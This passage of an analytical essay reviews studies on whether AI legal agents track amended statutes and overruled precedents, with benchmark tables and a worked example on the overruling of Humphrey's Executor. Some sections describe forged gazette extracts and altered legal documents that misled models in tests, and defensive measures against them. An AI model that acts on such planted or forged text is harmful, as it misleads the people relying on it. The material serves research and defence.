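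In the paper's example of a dispute over a will, the agent first searched the web and learned that China's Civil Code had changed the rule on notarised wills in 2021. It then fetched the earlier statute from the dated collection, because the events took place between 2001 and 2004. This division of labour works well because web commentary is good for finding out that a rule has changed, and the collection supplies the exact wording in force on the relevant date.

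### Where no dated collection exists

Both studies depended on collections of legal texts that many jurisdictions lack. Germany has no public, authoritative, machine-readable database of past versions of its statutes, so Prior and colleagues used buzer.de, a private website with unofficial texts. Fan and colleagues left court decisions out of the collection they built, citing the central role of statutes in Chinese law. In England or the United States, an agent that relied on a collection without court decisions would miss much of the law.

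Supporters can reply that someone only has to build each collection once, and that researchers in France and Thailand have already assembled thousands of dated provisions. But building a collection from a gazette means applying every amendment in order, and GPT-4.1-mini applied only half of the German amendments exactly right in the earlier test. Even a collection that covers only current law is much better than none for an agent that mostly deals with current events.

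Every collection also lags behind the law. A maintainer could limit the damage by marking each copy with the number of the last gazette issue it includes. The agent could then read any later issues, or pass the case to a person if one of them mentions the section it needs. Like a supplier's review trigger, this check would miss a court decision that overrules an earlier one.

### Checking whether a fetched text is current

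A developer might add a second model to check whether the texts behind an answer are still in force. Shah and colleagues tested this arrangement with internet standards. When a faulty amendment record listed replaced documents as current, the checking models failed to catch most of them. They give three ordinary reasons for gaps in such records: consolidated texts lag behind new rules, software that extracts amendments overlooks some, and registers cover only the documents that their makers included.

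The finding held when the team deleted a different random half of the 48 replacements from the record. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 22 of the 24 affected errors from the texts alone and 4 with the faulty record. GPT-5.5 fell from 24 to 10, Claude Opus 4.5 from 19 to 12 and Gemma 4 26B from 17 to none. To test whether the models had noticed the conflict but had no way to report it, the team added "the record and the evidence disagree" to the permitted reasons. Gemini used that reason for 14 of the 24 errors in the first set, and the other three models used it for three at most.

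With a complete record, the models caught 47 or 48 of the 48 errors, which is what a simple program that looks up each document in the record would do. A model is therefore useful mainly where the record has a gap, and showing it the record makes it worse at exactly that job. This suggests splitting the work. A program checks the record, a model that never sees the record compares the texts, and a warning from either one counts. The results that Shah's team published are enough to work out how this would have done with the first faulty record:

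| Model | Errors caught by a model with record and texts | Errors caught by splitting the work | False alarms, record and texts | False alarms, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 33 of 48 | 47 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 8 of 48 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25 of 48 | 47 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 6 of 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33 of 48 | 41 of 48 | 4 of 48 | 9 of 48 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 23 of 48 | 37 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 6 of 48 |

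The false alarms are documents that a newer document had updated but not replaced. For the landlord's agent, a false alarm takes up a few minutes of someone's time, but a missed amendment can lead to a tenant losing the flat.

Changes to statutes would probably be harder to detect. The models seem to have treated the resemblance between two documents as a sign that one had replaced the other. When the titles were nearly identical, the models caught between 29 and 33 of 33 replacements from the texts alone. When the titles differed, GPT-5.5 caught 13 of 15, Claude caught 7, and Gemma caught 2. An act that amends a statute usually doesn't resemble it. For example, the title of the Fourth Bureaucracy Relief Act doesn't indicate that the act changes how a tenant can object to losing a home.

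### Questions the agent never asks

In every test so far, the researchers put a legal question to the model. An agent at work instead receives an email and an instruction such as "answer the post". It may send the landlord's standard refusal without considering whether the form of the objection matters legally, in which case even a perfect collection of legal sources is useless. Tests of legal ability do not measure whether an agent recognizes a legal matter on its own. Kolt and colleagues recommend testing whether AI systems inquire into the legality of what they are about to do, whether they pick out the legally relevant facts, and how readily they consult legal sources.

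A rough calculation shows how much depends on it. If an agent looks up the law in a share s of the cases that need it and otherwise answers from memory, its accuracy is

s × a + (1 − s) × m

where a is its accuracy with look-up and m its accuracy from memory. With GPT-5.1's outcomes on new law, 83% and 40%, an agent that looks up half the cases is right 62% of the time. To be right 80% of the time it has to look up 92% of them.

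The obvious remedy is to have a program require a search for the applicable rules before the agent sends a letter that denies someone a right, ends a contract or demands money. Although this is a written constraint, it rarely needs revising, because it lists only types of action and leaves the content of the law to the search. The agent will still miss duties that arise when it does nothing, such as answering by a deadline it never learns about.

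### False texts and sudden changes

An agent that acts on whatever text it fetches can be deceived. A tenant could attach a forged extract from the gazette to an email, or a fraudster could publish an invented version of a tax rule online. Shah and colleagues summarise two studies from 2026 that suggest such tricks would often work. In one, agents adopted corrupted output from their tools more than a third of the time, whichever tool it was, and rarely warned the user. In the other, language models relied too heavily on false legal sources that looked authoritative, and larger models seemed more susceptible.

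The developer can reduce this risk by fetching statutes only from a fixed list of sources and by treating any law quoted in an incoming message as the sender's claim. The agent should also store the text it relied on so that someone can later check it against the official version. These measures increase reliance on the listed sources, and an error in one of them or a successful attack on it would affect every agent that uses it.

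O'Keefe and colleagues raise a related worry that applies even if updates work perfectly. A single district judge in the United States could change the interpretation of a law for all law-following agents at once. People would put great pressure on such a judge, and a mistaken or eccentric ruling would do more harm than it does among human officials and companies, who respond at different speeds and sometimes wait for an appeal. The group suggests that panels of judges, drawn at random from around the country, should be the first to hear disputes about the law that governs these agents.

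In the German test, the date filter removed every version of a section that was not in force on the relevant day, so the search should not have given the model any superseded text. Yet 25 to 30 percent of the answers on new law did not earn a full mark for applying the right version, and the reason is unknown. In some cases the search may have missed the section, or the answer may not have stated the version clearly enough for the grader. In others the model may have had the current text in its prompt but answered from the version it remembered.

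## Whether models follow an amended statute or the one they learned

When a model learned a rule in training and its prompt contains an amended version, it could follow either. If the landlord's agent fetches the current section 574b but applies the old one, looking up the law has achieved nothing. Correcting a line in the system prompt is equally useless if the model doesn't follow the correction.

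Models sometimes reproduce the statute they learned even when the prompt contains an amended version. *BLT* (2023) tests models on simple clerical work with legal texts. One test makes a small but meaningful change to a subsection of the US Code, puts the amended text in the prompt and asks the model to return that subsection. Some models returned the original wording. Claude 2.1 did so on 17 of 1,000 fresh prompts (1.7%). That rate is low and the model dates from 2023, but the task required only copying.

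The Thai experiment suggests the opposite for newer systems, since the stronger models seemed to rely more closely on the text in the prompt. But copying a text or following it in general is easier than noticing that one changed phrase reverses the outcome.

### Thirty-one kinds of amendment

*LawShift* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether software that predicts court judgments adapts to a revised statute. It divided an article of law into six components. An invented example is "A trader who knowingly sells fake medicine, and thereby endangers health, faces up to three years in prison." The trader is the subject, selling is the action and fake medicine is the object. Endangering health is an objective condition, "knowingly" is a subjective condition, and up to three years in prison is the sentence.

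An amendment can widen or narrow the scope of a component, add or remove a condition, or change the sentence. Combining these changes with the components gave 31 types of revision.

No court has decided cases under an invented amendment, so there are no judgments to compare the answers with. The team used metamorphic testing, a software engineering method that checks whether two outputs are related as they should be. For a trader who didn't know the medicine was fake, an amendment that deletes "knowingly" should change the verdict from innocent to guilty, while one that only raises the maximum sentence should leave it unchanged. A model passes a test when it gives the expected output for the edited facts.

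The five models ranged from older neural networks to large language models, and none can be newer than 2025. The results by type were:

| Revision | Result |
|---|---|
| The outcome should stay the same | Models were reliable |
| The outcome should change | Models struggled badly |
| Only the sentence changes | Large language models adapted better than on other revisions |
| The new wording names the change explicitly | Every model did better than when the wording only implied it |

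The good results in the first row are weak evidence that models follow amendments, since a model that ignored the amendment would also pass those tests. Changes to criminal sentences are probably easier because the model can copy the new number from the article.

Han and colleagues conclude from the last row that models may be matching keywords instead of working out what the new text means. The reform of section 574b would be difficult for such a model because it relaxes a condition, which changes the outcome, and because the new wording, *in Textform*, doesn't mention email.

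### An Indian amendment from 2018

John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, tested chatbots on a real amendment that was more than seven years old, India's Specific Relief (Amendment) Act of 2018. If a seller refuses to hand over a house, an Indian court can order the sale to go ahead instead of awarding damages, a remedy called specific performance. Judges used to have discretion to refuse it, but under the amendment they should ordinarily grant it, with some exceptions.

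The team wrote 60 short cases, removing names and dates so that the systems would be less likely to recognise famous judgments. Fifty concerned settled contract law, and ten concerned specific relief and the 2018 changes. In early 2026, the team tested ChatGPT running GPT-5.2, Meta AI inside WhatsApp, and Perplexity, which searches the web before it answers. For each case, the systems had to give a verdict, the legal basis for it and a confidence score from 1 to 10.

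| Cases | ChatGPT | Perplexity | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled contract law (50) | 46 right | 40 right | 36 right |
| Specific relief and the 2018 changes (10) | 7 right | 6 right | 5 right |
| Wrong answers overall | 7 | 14 | 19 |
| Of these, with confidence of 9 or 10 | 4 | 9 | 19 |

All three systems did worse on the questions about the amendment, but there were only ten of them. Accuracy had already been falling from one group of ten to the next, and each system got only one more answer right on the preceding group, about damages and contract terms, than on the amendment. The drop could therefore be largely due to harder questions.

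The confidence scores are more worrying, because every wrong answer from Meta AI came with a score of at least 9. A supplier could not have used a low score as a signal to call a lawyer. The prompt may have inflated the scores by instructing the systems to answer as a Supreme Court judge and give a definitive verdict.

John and colleagues describe two of the errors in detail. Perplexity invented a seven-day period for sellers to fix a breach, although the amended Act requires the buyer to give at least 30 days' written notice before hiring someone else to do the job. Meta AI treated whether the amendment covers older contracts as settled, and did not account for the Supreme Court's recall in late 2024 of its 2022 ruling on the point. Neither error simply repeats the rule from before 2018.

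### Why a model might give the old answer

The simplest explanation is that the model doesn't know about the amendment. Parliament may have passed it after the model's knowledge cutoff, or the training data may have contained too little about it. If so, the model should improve once it receives the new text. This happened in the German test, where dated retrieval doubled GPT-5.1's share of correct outcomes on new law.

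A 2018 Act lies well within the training data of a 2026 chatbot, so John and colleagues suspect another cause. They propose that decades of judgments under the old rule outweigh the one newer text, which they call "precedent overfitting". They acknowledge that they could not look inside the systems and so cannot establish the cause. If they are right, errors should persist for years after an amendment and shrink as courts publish judgments under the new rule. The audit tested only one amendment at one point in time, so it could not check either prediction.

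*TW-LegalBench* (2026), a test of Taiwanese law, similarly attributes LawShift's results to models falling back on outdated concepts from their training. Keyword matching explains Han and colleagues' own results at least as well. A model that reads the amended article poorly can miss the change even if it remembers nothing about the old version.

A model may also have all the information it needs and fail to use it, in which case more reasoning should help. An experiment in South Korea lets us check this.

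### Old and new rules in Korea

*CALRK-Bench* (Jung, Yoon and Cho, 2026) described the legal change in the prompt, so the model did not have to remember it. The model also received a summary of a real judgment and had to choose which of four combinations of offence date and trial date would lead a court to a similar result. Some judgments followed the old rule and others the new one. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

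| Model and amount of reasoning | Old rule governs | New rule governs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal | 5% | 60% |
| GPT-5, low | 43% | 75% |
| GPT-5, medium | 50% | 75% |
| GPT-5, high | 49% | 77% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal | 20% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low | 72% | 82% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 62% |
| Qwen3-30B, without reasoning | 6% | 56% |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 48% | 58% |

More reasoning raised GPT-5's average from 33% to 63%, and most of that gain came from moving from the minimal to the low setting. The prompt contained the same information at every setting, so the model had failed to use it at the lowest one. That supports the third explanation, at least for models from 2024 and 2025.

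The errors also went in the opposite direction from the one John and colleagues propose. Llama never chose the right dates when the old rule governed, so it was applying the new rule to cases that the new rule didn't cover. The Indian and Korean results could both be true if models lean towards whichever rule is more prominent. That may be the old rule when a model answers from memory, because it appears in thousands of old judgments, and the new rule when a prompt announces a change. Nobody has tested this directly.

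The Korean timing test provides little evidence about amended statutes. Of its 100 questions, 48 concern changes of precedent and 44 concern laws that the Constitutional Court struck down. Only eight concern statutory amendments, and the published scores do not separate them from the rest.

Jung and colleagues also tested whether models notice that a provision is missing. They took questions from legal aid consultations and supplied all, some or none of the provisions needed to answer them. When only some were supplied, the correct response was to pick the missing provision from a list. More reasoning lowered scores on this test. GPT-5's score fell from 72% to 65% when its reasoning was raised from minimal to low, and Qwen3 scored 65% in its reasoning version, compared with 76% in its non-reasoning version.

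Jung and colleagues suspect that the models filled the gap from memory, then reasoned to a confident answer. To test this, they inserted unrelated passages of Chinese law before the question, since earlier research found that extra context can make models rely less on memory. GPT-5's accuracy rose by up to 4.4 points at the low setting, while random characters made almost no difference. The effect is small, but it is a reason to be careful with partial look-ups, because an agent that fetches section 574b without section 126b, which defines text form, may supply its own definition.

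### Changes that should matter and changes that should not

An agent that changes its answer with every change in its prompt's wording isn't following the law either. *Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai et al., 2026) uses two kinds of edits to measure both problems in Chinese criminal law. Some edits should alter the result, such as turning an intentional act into a negligent one or moving an amount across a legal threshold, while others should not, such as adding an irrelevant expert opinion, a misleading reference to another statute or an instruction to reach a particular verdict.

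The study compared GPT-5.2 alone with LexGuard, a system that adds written constraints to the same model. Language models first translate the statutes into logical conditions. When a case arrives, one AI agent argues for the prosecution and another for the defence, each collecting facts and proposing articles. Z3, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, then rejects articles whose conditions the facts do not meet.

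| Measure | GPT-5.2 alone | LexGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its answer when it should | 74% | 84% |
| Scored for the correct statutes after such a change | 69% | 77% |
| Kept the same answer under a misleading addition | 6% | 26% |
| Kept an originally correct answer under a misleading addition | 1% | 16% |

LexGuard did better on every measure, but it was still easy to mislead. The measure in the first row is also generous, because Chen and colleagues' formula counts any change of answer, even to another wrong one. GPT-5.2 changed its answer in 94% of the cases with misleading additions, so a tendency to change answers is weak evidence of legal understanding. However, the misleading additions were deliberate attacks, and a routine tenancy file would contain few of them.

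The logical check seems to account for much of LexGuard's performance. A separate test on real cases measured how well the system chose the specific articles that applied, using F1, a score that penalises both wrong and missing articles. LexGuard scored 79% and the bare model 70%. Without Z3, LexGuard scored 61%, so the arguing agents made results worse than the bare model's when nothing checked their proposals.

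These tests changed the facts of the case or the surrounding prompt but not the statutes, so they do not show how LexGuard would handle an amendment. Someone would have to translate the new article into conditions again, and Chen and colleagues list errors in that translation among the system's main weaknesses. They also limited LexGuard to statutes, excluding case law and deliberately vague provisions.

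### Writing the amendment into the weights

A developer could instead try to replace the old rule inside the model. *LeKUBE* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2024) tested several ways of doing so. Law students invented amendments to 180 articles of China's Criminal Law and Civil Code, so no model could have seen the changes before. For each amendment, they wrote a multiple-choice question about a concrete case, and the amendment changed the correct answer.

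The team used four Chinese models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, which are small and old by current standards. They first trained two of the models further on existing Chinese law, to make sure they knew the rules that were about to change.

Full fine-tuning continues training on the new articles and can adjust every weight. LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Knowledge editing is meant to change only what the new fact requires. ROME, for example, writes the new fact into one layer. Self-Edit has the model write questions and answers about the new article, then trains it on them.

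Each score below is an average over the four models.

| Method | Recites the new article exactly | Applies it to a case |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 1% | 37% |
| Correct article in the prompt | 39% | 51% |
| Keyword search over old and new versions | 12% | 36% |
| Full fine-tuning | 66% | 31% |
| LoRA | 1% | 36% |
| Self-Edit | 73% | 39% |
| ROME | 1% | 10% |

Fine-tuning taught models to recite the new law but not to apply it. One of the four, ChatLaw, answered no case correctly after fine-tuning. The other three recited 88% of the new articles word for word, but their accuracy on cases was 41%, compared with 40% before the update. Similarly, the model in the trading-charter experiment could recite its charter but no longer followed it. Passing a recitation test would therefore be a poor reason for a supplier to trust an updated model.

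The models also learned the articles in only one direction. They could give an article's wording from its number, but their score for naming an article from its wording fell slightly after full fine-tuning, from 28% to 25%. With the correct article in the prompt, they scored 90%.

Even then, they applied the article correctly in only half the cases. The other half can't be explained by missing knowledge, but it can be explained by small models' weak legal reasoning. Current models would surely do better with the text in front of them. It is less clear that they would also do better after an edit to their weights, because the gap between reciting and applying the article seems to come from the training method. Training on worked examples might close that gap. Self-Edit, which included a little training on worked examples, was the only method of changing the weights that did better on average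 than no update.

#### Damage to other knowledge

Training a model on new articles can erase knowledge and skills it should keep. Wang and colleagues tested models on 60 unamended articles and found that Self-Edit and ROME badly damaged the models' grasp of those articles. ROME also broke the models' ability to follow instructions, and three of the four no longer named any article when the question required one. Damage can build up with the number of edits. One model got 36% of the cases right when the team edited in one chapter at a time, but none once the team had edited in all nine.

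Methods that changed few weights, such as LoRA, did less damage, but they also taught the models almost nothing new.

Even if an edit to the model's weights cleanly replaced *schriftlich* with *in Textform*, it would correct the agent's answer for objections from 2025 but make its answer for 2024 objections wrong. Wang and colleagues recognise that legal models must choose between old and new law depending on the case, but in their multiple-choice questions only the new answer counts as correct.

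#### Training in order of time

The Ukrainian experiment with chronological training gives a more hopeful result for general-purpose classifiers, which improved on wartime cases and did not get worse at peacetime ones. But a classifier that had first trained on a large body of legal text lost 5.6 points on peacetime cases after the same chronological training, so specialised legal training did not protect the older knowledge. Ovcharov ran each chronological sequence only twice and the reverse order only once.

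A classifier that still scores well on old cases has also not necessarily retained the old law, because it can predict who won a peacetime dispute from the type of claim and the evidence without representing any particular rule. The experiment did not test whether the classifier could apply the 2010 and 2024 versions of the same article to the same facts.

LexTempus, a method that Prior and colleagues describe, tries to avoid forgetting old law by freezing the main model and training a growing collection of small add-on modules, called adapters, as the law changes. The developer can keep the old knowledge for historical cases and audits. The developer still needs a way to choose the right module for each case, which is the same problem as choosing the right version of a statute. Prior and colleagues also point out that such methods adapt only after the new law appears in the training data,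 whereas a rule file can hold an amendment before it takes effect.

### What this means for the three approaches

There is fairly strong evidence that developers shouldn't rely on a model's weights for the current wording of the law, although most of it comes from small models. For law look-up, the evidence suggests that putting the right text in the prompt helps a lot but leaves errors that better search can't remove. Perplexity could search the web and still missed four of ten questions on specific relief. Developers also have to make sure that the model reasons long enough to use what it finds. They should test it on amendments that reverse the outcome, because a model can pass tests in which the answer stays the same without reading the new text.

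Written constraints have an advantage where a program makes the final decision, because the program never learned the old rule. LexGuard's results suggest that such a check also helps with changed facts. A rule in a system prompt lacks this protection, since the model may still apply the one it learned.

Reason-based training could make models better or worse at following amended laws, and the evidence doesn't settle which. The models tested in LawShift did worse when an amendment only implied its effect than when it stated the effect. A model trained on why the law requires a lasting record should more easily infer that *in Textform* covers an email. But a model trained on good reasons for requiring signatures may also be more likely to keep applying that requirement after the law changes than a model that learned only the rule.

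No published study seems to have tested a model trained on the reasons behind rules and a rule-constrained model on the same legal change. Chen and colleagues compared a constrained system with an unconstrained one, but they never amended a statute, and they did not train GPT-5.2 on the reasons behind any of the articles. The midtraining experiments did not change the rules either. The public *LawShift* dataset already has the material for a combined test. For each type of revision, it contains the articles and cases from before and after the change, so a researcher could check whether each kind of model changes its answer when the revision requires it and keeps it otherwise.

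## New court decisions and overruled precedents

An agent that has fetched the amended section 574b has the new rule in its prompt. When a court changes the law, there is often no amended text to fetch, so the agent has to detect that a newer decision exists, retrieve it, and work out how much of the old law still applies.

### Why case law is harder to track than statutes

Case law is the body of court decisions that later courts treat as authority. Its rules often have no fixed wording. A decision is authority for its holding, the rule the court needed to reach its result. Caputo explains that lawyers in later cases use the facts of the earlier case to argue about what that rule is. If Germany's highest civil court held that WhatsApp messages count as text form, a landlord's lawyer could still argue that the holding doesn't cover messages that delete themselves after a day.

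A decision also binds only some courts. A US federal court of appeals sets precedent for the trial courts in its own region, called a circuit, and the Supreme Court sets it for all circuits. When the Supreme Court is unclear, the circuits can diverge. *Disfavored Precedent as a Challenge for the Lower Federal Courts* (Bradley and Grove, 2026) describes how this happened with the *Lemon* test, a 1971 test of whether the government has unlawfully favoured religion. In 2019 the Supreme Court allowed a cross on public land, but no majority agreed on whether the test still applied. Several appeals courts added up the votes in the separate opinions and concluded that it no longer did, at least for public displays. A judge in another circuit criticised this method in 2021. For a few years, whether a town's cross was lawful could depend on the circuit.

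An overruling can be partial. *Supreme Court Decisions Overruled* (2014), a table from the US government's publisher, the GPO, marks some entries "in part". One 1923 decision overruled an earlier case and qualified another. An overruling can also be implied, when a new decision contradicts an old one without saying whether the old one still stands. *Overruled by Implication*, a 2009 law review article, calls this a long-standing practice of the Supreme Court.

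Lower court decisions are even less secure. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) cites an estimate that higher courts reverse about 7.8% of them. The researchers decided against having their search tool for defence lawyers search case law directly, because it could not tell which decisions were still good law.

### The end of *Humphrey's Executor*

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer law, has five commissioners. By statute, the president may remove one only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld that limit in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). In March 2025, President Trump fired Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter without alleging any of the three grounds, and she sued. The trial court considered itself bound by *Humphrey's* and ruled for her.

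On 29 June 2026, six of the nine Supreme Court justices held in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that the limit violates the Constitution, and they overruled whatever was left of *Humphrey's*. The statute's wording did not change. Dozens of agencies have similar protections for their leaders, and the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains how little the Court decided about them. The last column of the table covers what an agent should do if someone orders it to process a removal without cause.

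| Official | Legal position on 30 June 2026 | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| FTC commissioner | The president can remove them at will | Carry out the order |
| Member of the National Labor Relations Board | Probably the same, but the Court did not rule on it | Ask a lawyer |
| Governor of the Federal Reserve | Still protected, under *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day | Refuse |
| Tax Court judge | The Court left the question open | Ask a lawyer |

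### The day before and the day after

Suppose a government personnel office uses an agent to stop departing officials' pay and close their accounts. It receives an order to remove an FTC commissioner over policy differences on 28 June and again on 30 June. On 28 June, *Humphrey's* still prohibited the removal, although the Supreme Court's interim order in *Trump v. Slaughter* (22 September 2025) had already suspended the ruling that reinstated Slaughter.

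A written constraint might read "do not process the removal of an FTC commissioner unless the order names one of the three grounds". The program correctly blocks the order on 28 June but wrongly blocks it again on 30 June. A review trigger for amendments misses an overruling, so the rule file would also have to list *Humphrey's* as a source, and someone would have to check new decisions for that name. The correction is also easy to get wrong, because a supplier who deleted the constraint for all independent agencies would let the agent process the unlawful removal of a Federal Reserve governor.

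The result for a reason-trained model depends on which reasons it learned. Congress protected the commissioners so that they could regulate without fear of dismissal over politics. A model that learned this reason blocks the order on both days, because the reason did not change. A model that learned the principle behind the Court's recent decisions, that anyone who wields executive power must answer to the president, allows the removal on both days and is wrong on the first. A model taught the right principle might therefore predict an overruling, as suggested earlier, but it would probably also apply the principle too broadly. The Court upheld the protection of Federal Reserve governors because of that institution's "distinct historical tradition". The three dissenting justices asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt, and a model could not work out the exemption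 from the principle alone.

A look-up system that searches only statutes finds the same protection on both days and blocks the order both times. One that also searches court decisions has to find *Slaughter* among ninety years of opinions that cite *Humphrey's* as good law. The date filter that worked for German statutes does not help, because a decision has no end date until someone records one. Even with the new opinion in its prompt, the model has to interpret the Court's conditional statement that it overruled *Humphrey's* "if anything more is left" of it. The published document also includes a dissent that argues for keeping the old rule. Still, look-up is the only one of the three methods that could get both days right without anyone editing the agent, provided the collection is up to date and notes that *Slaughter* overruled *Humphrey's*.

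### Whether models can recognise an overruling

Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested whether models could supply such notes. They used 236 pairs of Supreme Court cases in which a majority had explicitly overruled the earlier decision. Each model received the full text of the later case (median 17,607 words) and had to name the overruled case or cases, confirm that the later case overruled the earlier one, and reject the reverse claim.

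| Model | Named every overruled case | Confirmed the true claim | Rejected the reverse claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71% | 75% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 42% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 6% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% | 12% | 92% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 1% | 97% |

Some models named only one of several overruled cases. Others named a case that the opinion merely mentioned or did not mention at all. When asked what a 1914 decision had overruled, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite named a case from 1925. Yet most models easily rejected the reverse claim. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the models can compare dates without following the legal argument. The test cannot fully establish this, because the right answer to the reverse claim was always "no", so a model inclined to say "no" would also do well.

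For an agent, the type of error on the second task matters more than the score, because an "unknown" can be referred to a lawyer, while wrongly denying an overruling leaves the overruled precedent in use. GPT-5 wrongly denied 55 of the 236 overrulings and answered "unknown" three times. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly denied only five and answered "unknown" 131 times.

The models did worse on older cases. GPT-5 correctly named the overruled cases in 82% of decisions since 1954, 54% of those from 1882 to 1953, and 35% of those from 1810 to 1881. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell less, from 75% to 72% to 65%. Only 17 pairs come from the earliest period. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to archaic language and training data that consist mostly of modern texts. Memorization may also have helped with the modern cases, since lawyers and journalists have written so much about them. It wouldn't help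 with an overruling from last week, so the 82% may be too high for the cases an agent most needs to catch.

Lawyers do this work with citators, commercial services such as Shepard's and KeyCite whose editors flag decisions that later courts have overruled or criticised. Citators also make mistakes. In *Validate Your Authority*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) asked language models to classify 239 citations that a citator had flagged as negative and a legal researcher had then checked. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best score on five broad categories, 79.1%, but a program that always chose "limited or distinguished", the category of 156 of the citations, would have scored 65%. In the category that matters most here, where the earlier decision was no longer valid, the model found 21 of 30 citations and raised four false alarms. With more than a dozen narrower labels, the best score was 67.7%.

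Both tests used models from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. But both tests also gave the model the right later case, whereas in practice an agent has to find it first, and search tools add errors. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a study in which commercial legal research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, even though their makers had advertised some of them as free of hallucinations.

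### Invented authority

A model that accepts a genuine overruling may also accept a fake one. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) studied how models respond to official-looking legal texts. It used EU legislation instead of court decisions, with 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one act affects another, for instance by repealing it or extending its validity. Each model answered from memory, then with the genuine documents, then with versions altered to mislead, for example by changing a date or the scope of a rule. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

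| Model | From memory | Genuine documents | Altered documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |

With the genuine documents, the stronger models handled legal change well. GPT-OSS 120B correctly answered 92.5% of questions about implied repeals, the legislative counterpart of implied overrulings, and 88.8% of questions about express repeals.

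The altered documents misled the larger models most, although the prompt allowed them to disregard a text that seemed misleading. Some of these errors are excusable, since a lawyer given a well-forged regulation would also get the law wrong. But GPT-OSS 120B scored 49 percentage points lower with altered documents than from memory, so it must have abandoned a right answer on at least 49% of the questions. Molfetta and colleagues think that reasoning models are more inclined to rationalise a text than to question it. They also conclude that the problem is worse in law than in medicine, but their figures only partly support this, because four of the seven models did worse with altered medical texts than with altered legal ones.

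A fake Supreme Court decision could therefore make an agent stop following a legal limit. An agent whose training ended in 2025 can't check *Slaughter* against its memory, so it should accept the opinion only from a trusted source, such as the Court's own website, as with statutes.

### Following a precedent that is about to fall

An agent with good legal judgement might have predicted that the Supreme Court would overrule *Humphrey's*. In 1988 the Court doubted the decision's description of the FTC, and from 2010 on it refused in several cases to extend the decision. In September 2025 it agreed to consider overruling *Humphrey's*. Before the Court ruled, the agent could have applied either the existing rule or the one it expected.

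Lower courts must follow a US Supreme Court precedent that directly applies until the Supreme Court overrules it, even if later decisions have undermined it. In *Rodriguez de Quijas v. Shearson/American Express, Inc.* (1989), investors sued their broker despite having agreed to settle disputes by arbitration. A 1953 precedent, *Wilko v. Swan*, entitled them to go to court, but the appeals court ruled against them because it thought later decisions had reduced *Wilko* to "obsolescence". The Supreme Court agreed that *Wilko* was wrong and overruled it, but held that the appeals court should have followed it anyway, "leaving to this Court the prerogative of overruling its own decisions".

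The Supreme Court repeated the instruction in *Agostini v. Felton* (1997) and added, in a passage that the Election Law Blog quotes, that lower courts should not conclude that its newer decisions have overruled an older one by implication. *A President Unbound*, an article in the *California Law Review*, argues that *Slaughter* "effectively overruled" cases besides *Humphrey's*. Under *Agostini*, a lower court would still have to apply any of those cases that directly controls the dispute before it.

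An agent could use a refinement from Bradley and Grove, who think lower courts should give a precedent less weight when binding Supreme Court decisions have criticised or narrowed it. They think lower courts should ignore remarks in separate opinions, the Supreme Court's failure to mention a precedent, and changes in related areas of law or in the Court's methods. For *Humphrey's*, this means still applying the 1935 rule to the FTC, the agency it was about, but not extending it to new kinds of agency. The appeals court in Slaughter's case reasoned in much the same way.

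Other weakened precedents support this caution. When the Supreme Court decided a school prayer case in 1992 without the *Lemon* test, some observers declared the test dead. The Court used it again a year later and did not formally abandon it until 2022. The Court last applied *Chevron*, a 1984 doctrine on deferring to government agencies, in 2016 but did not overrule it until 2024. An agent that treated each precedent as gone when it first seemed to be would have been 30 years early on *Lemon* and eight years early on *Chevron*.

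### Law as a prediction

The opposing view goes back to Oliver Wendell Holmes, who defined the law in *The Path of the Law* (1897) as predictions of what courts will do. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss a version of this for law-following AI, in which an agent judges whether an action is legal by predicting how a court would rule on it. They say this account is incomplete because courts also have to explain their conclusions. On Holmes's view, an agent that was confident in June 2026 that the Supreme Court would overrule *Humphrey's* had good reason to treat it as no longer law.

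The two views conflict less often than it seems, because most cases never reach the Supreme Court. A good prediction of what a trial judge will do with a weakened precedent is that the judge will follow it, as happened in Slaughter's case. The prediction changes only if the Supreme Court overrules the precedent before the case ends. If the chance of that is h in any year and the case lasts T years, the overall chance is

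1 − (1 − h)^T

*Lemon* lasted 30 years after observers first pronounced it dead, so h can be estimated at 1/30. At that rate, the chance of the new rule arriving during a three-year case was about 10%, so someone who followed Holmes should also have relied on *Lemon*. For *Humphrey's*, h was far higher once the Court had agreed to reconsider it, and only then did the two views clearly lead to different conclusions.

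The instruction in *Rodriguez de Quijas* binds judges, not private people or presidents. Trump acted against a controlling precedent and won, and people often challenge a precedent by violating it and defending themselves in court. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and their coauthors would also let an agent take some legal risks. An agent therefore needs another reason to follow a weakened precedent. One reason is that judges disagree about which precedents will be overruled, but thousands of copies of one model would tend to make the same guess and could end a rule in practice before any court overruled it.

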